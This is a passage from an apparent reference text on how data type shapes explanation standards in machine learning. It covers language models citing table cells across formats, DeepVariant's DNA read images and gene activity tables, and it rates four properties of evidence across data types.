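The models answered questions about as well from JSON as from Markdown, but with JSON they almost never cited the right cells. Alqurnawi and colleagues suggest that an image preserves the layout, so models can follow rows and columns, whereas with JSON they have to work out the structure from a sequence of text. The models may simply have found the right fact but miscounted the rows, which would also explain the very low score for rows. Images weren't always best. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, Qwen3-VL cited the right cells for 49.0% of the Markdown tables and 44.4% of the images.

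A reader couldn't have relied on the models' stated confidence to spot the errors. With JSON and a worked example in the prompt, Gemma3's stated confidence was always very high, but it cited the right cells only 0.6% of the time.

These scores measure how well the models found the cells marked as ground truth for an answer that the researchers supplied. They don't measure faithfulness, because nobody checked which cells drove a model's own answer. The experiment does show that the format can greatly affect how well a model points to evidence, even though the same cells supported the answer in all three formats.

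It also shows that a localisation criterion can work for a table, as long as the question is a factual one.

### DNA as a picture and as a table

DeepVariant, a program from Google, turns DNA data into images. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short, error-prone fragments called reads. Software lines these up against a reference genome, and DeepVariant draws them as a picture in which each row is a read and each column is a position in the genome. The picture also includes other information, such as how reliable each base is. A convolutional network then predicts whether the person has zero, one or two copies of a possible genetic variant.

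The usual standard for images doesn't suit the pictures DeepVariant makes from DNA reads. Each picture is centred on the possible variant, so a map that always highlighted the middle would pass a localisation test even if it ignored the model. Blurring a patch would mix neighbouring rows, which come from different fragments of DNA. The usual standard for DNA doesn't suit them either, because it applies to networks that predict where a protein binds, whereas DeepVariant has to tell real variants from reading errors. A useful explanation might show whether the network relied on the number of reads containing the variant or on their quality.

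Genomic data can also be a table of gene activity, with a row for each patient and a column for each gene. The table contains no sequence of bases, so an explanation can't highlight a motif, whoever reads it and whatever they want to know. A biologist can instead look for groups of genes that work together, as in the leukaemia experiment that penalised unequal scores for linked genes. The gene activity table is the best evidence that the form of the data limits which explanations are possible, although the form doesn't determine which of those explanations is useful.

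### What "data type" may stand for

If the question matters so much, why does the type of data predict the usual standard so well? Probably because each type tends to come with the same few tasks, and those tasks tend to share four properties:

- Lay readers can name the units, so they can judge an explanation by eye.
- The evidence has a location, so a map can be right or wrong about where it is.
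- People or experiments can mark the evidence independently of the model, so a program can score thousands of maps.
- Researchers can change one part without producing nonsense, so removal tests are easier to interpret.

The ratings below are this reference's own analysis, not a result from any study. They describe a typical task for each type of data.

| Data and task | Units a lay reader can name | Evidence with a location | Independent annotation | Parts that can change sensibly |
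|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph: name the object | yes, as segments | yes | yes | rarely, because pixels need a fill |
| Audio: recognise an everyday sound | often, by ear | yes in time, but sounds overlap | partly, as start and end times | partly, because silence can affect the prediction |
| Text: judge a film review | yes | partly, because words work in combination | yes, but annotators disagree | partly, because deletion can reverse the meaning |
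| Graph: predict a molecule's effect | no, but chemists can | often, as a group of atoms | sometimes | rarely, because cutting bonds produces odd molecules |
| Table: decide on a loan | yes, if the columns have clear names | no | no | often, but some combinations are impossible |
| DNA: predict protein binding | no | often, as a motif | partly, because databases also use models | yes, but a mutation can add a new signal |

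The usual standards fit these ratings fairly well. Researchers can easily mark an object in a photograph but can't easily remove it, which favours comparing saliency maps with boxes drawn around the object. They can mutate any base in a DNA sequence, but lay readers can't judge the result, which favours simulated mutations and laboratory tests. A loan table has readable columns and values that can be changed, but no region to locate, which favours counterfactuals.

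This agreement is weak evidence, because the four properties come from those same standards. A better test is to look at cases where a property changes but the type of data doesn't. When a question about a table is factual, the evidence has a location, so Alqurnawi and colleagues could score citations against marked cells. The localisation criterion fails when the question is about a mutation, because there is no pathologist's outline, even though the data are still images.

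Only the last property depends mainly on the data, and even that depends partly on whether the model accepts incomplete inputs. Whether people can name the units depends on the reader, whether the evidence has a location depends on the label, and an annotation exists only if someone has made one.

Some cases don't fit this pattern well. Gene activity has no location, but known biological pathways provide independent annotations for it, so researchers judge its explanations more like those of DNA than those of a loan table. The pitch of a voice is easy to name and to change, but it isn't a separate part of the recording. A written explanation of a text can depend on a fact that appears nowhere in the input, such as Lyon being in France, so there may be no part to locate or remove.

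The four properties also leave out the purpose. The bank's table has the same properties whether the applicant or the auditor is reading the explanation, but advice to pay off $6,000 won't help the auditor find out why young people score so low.
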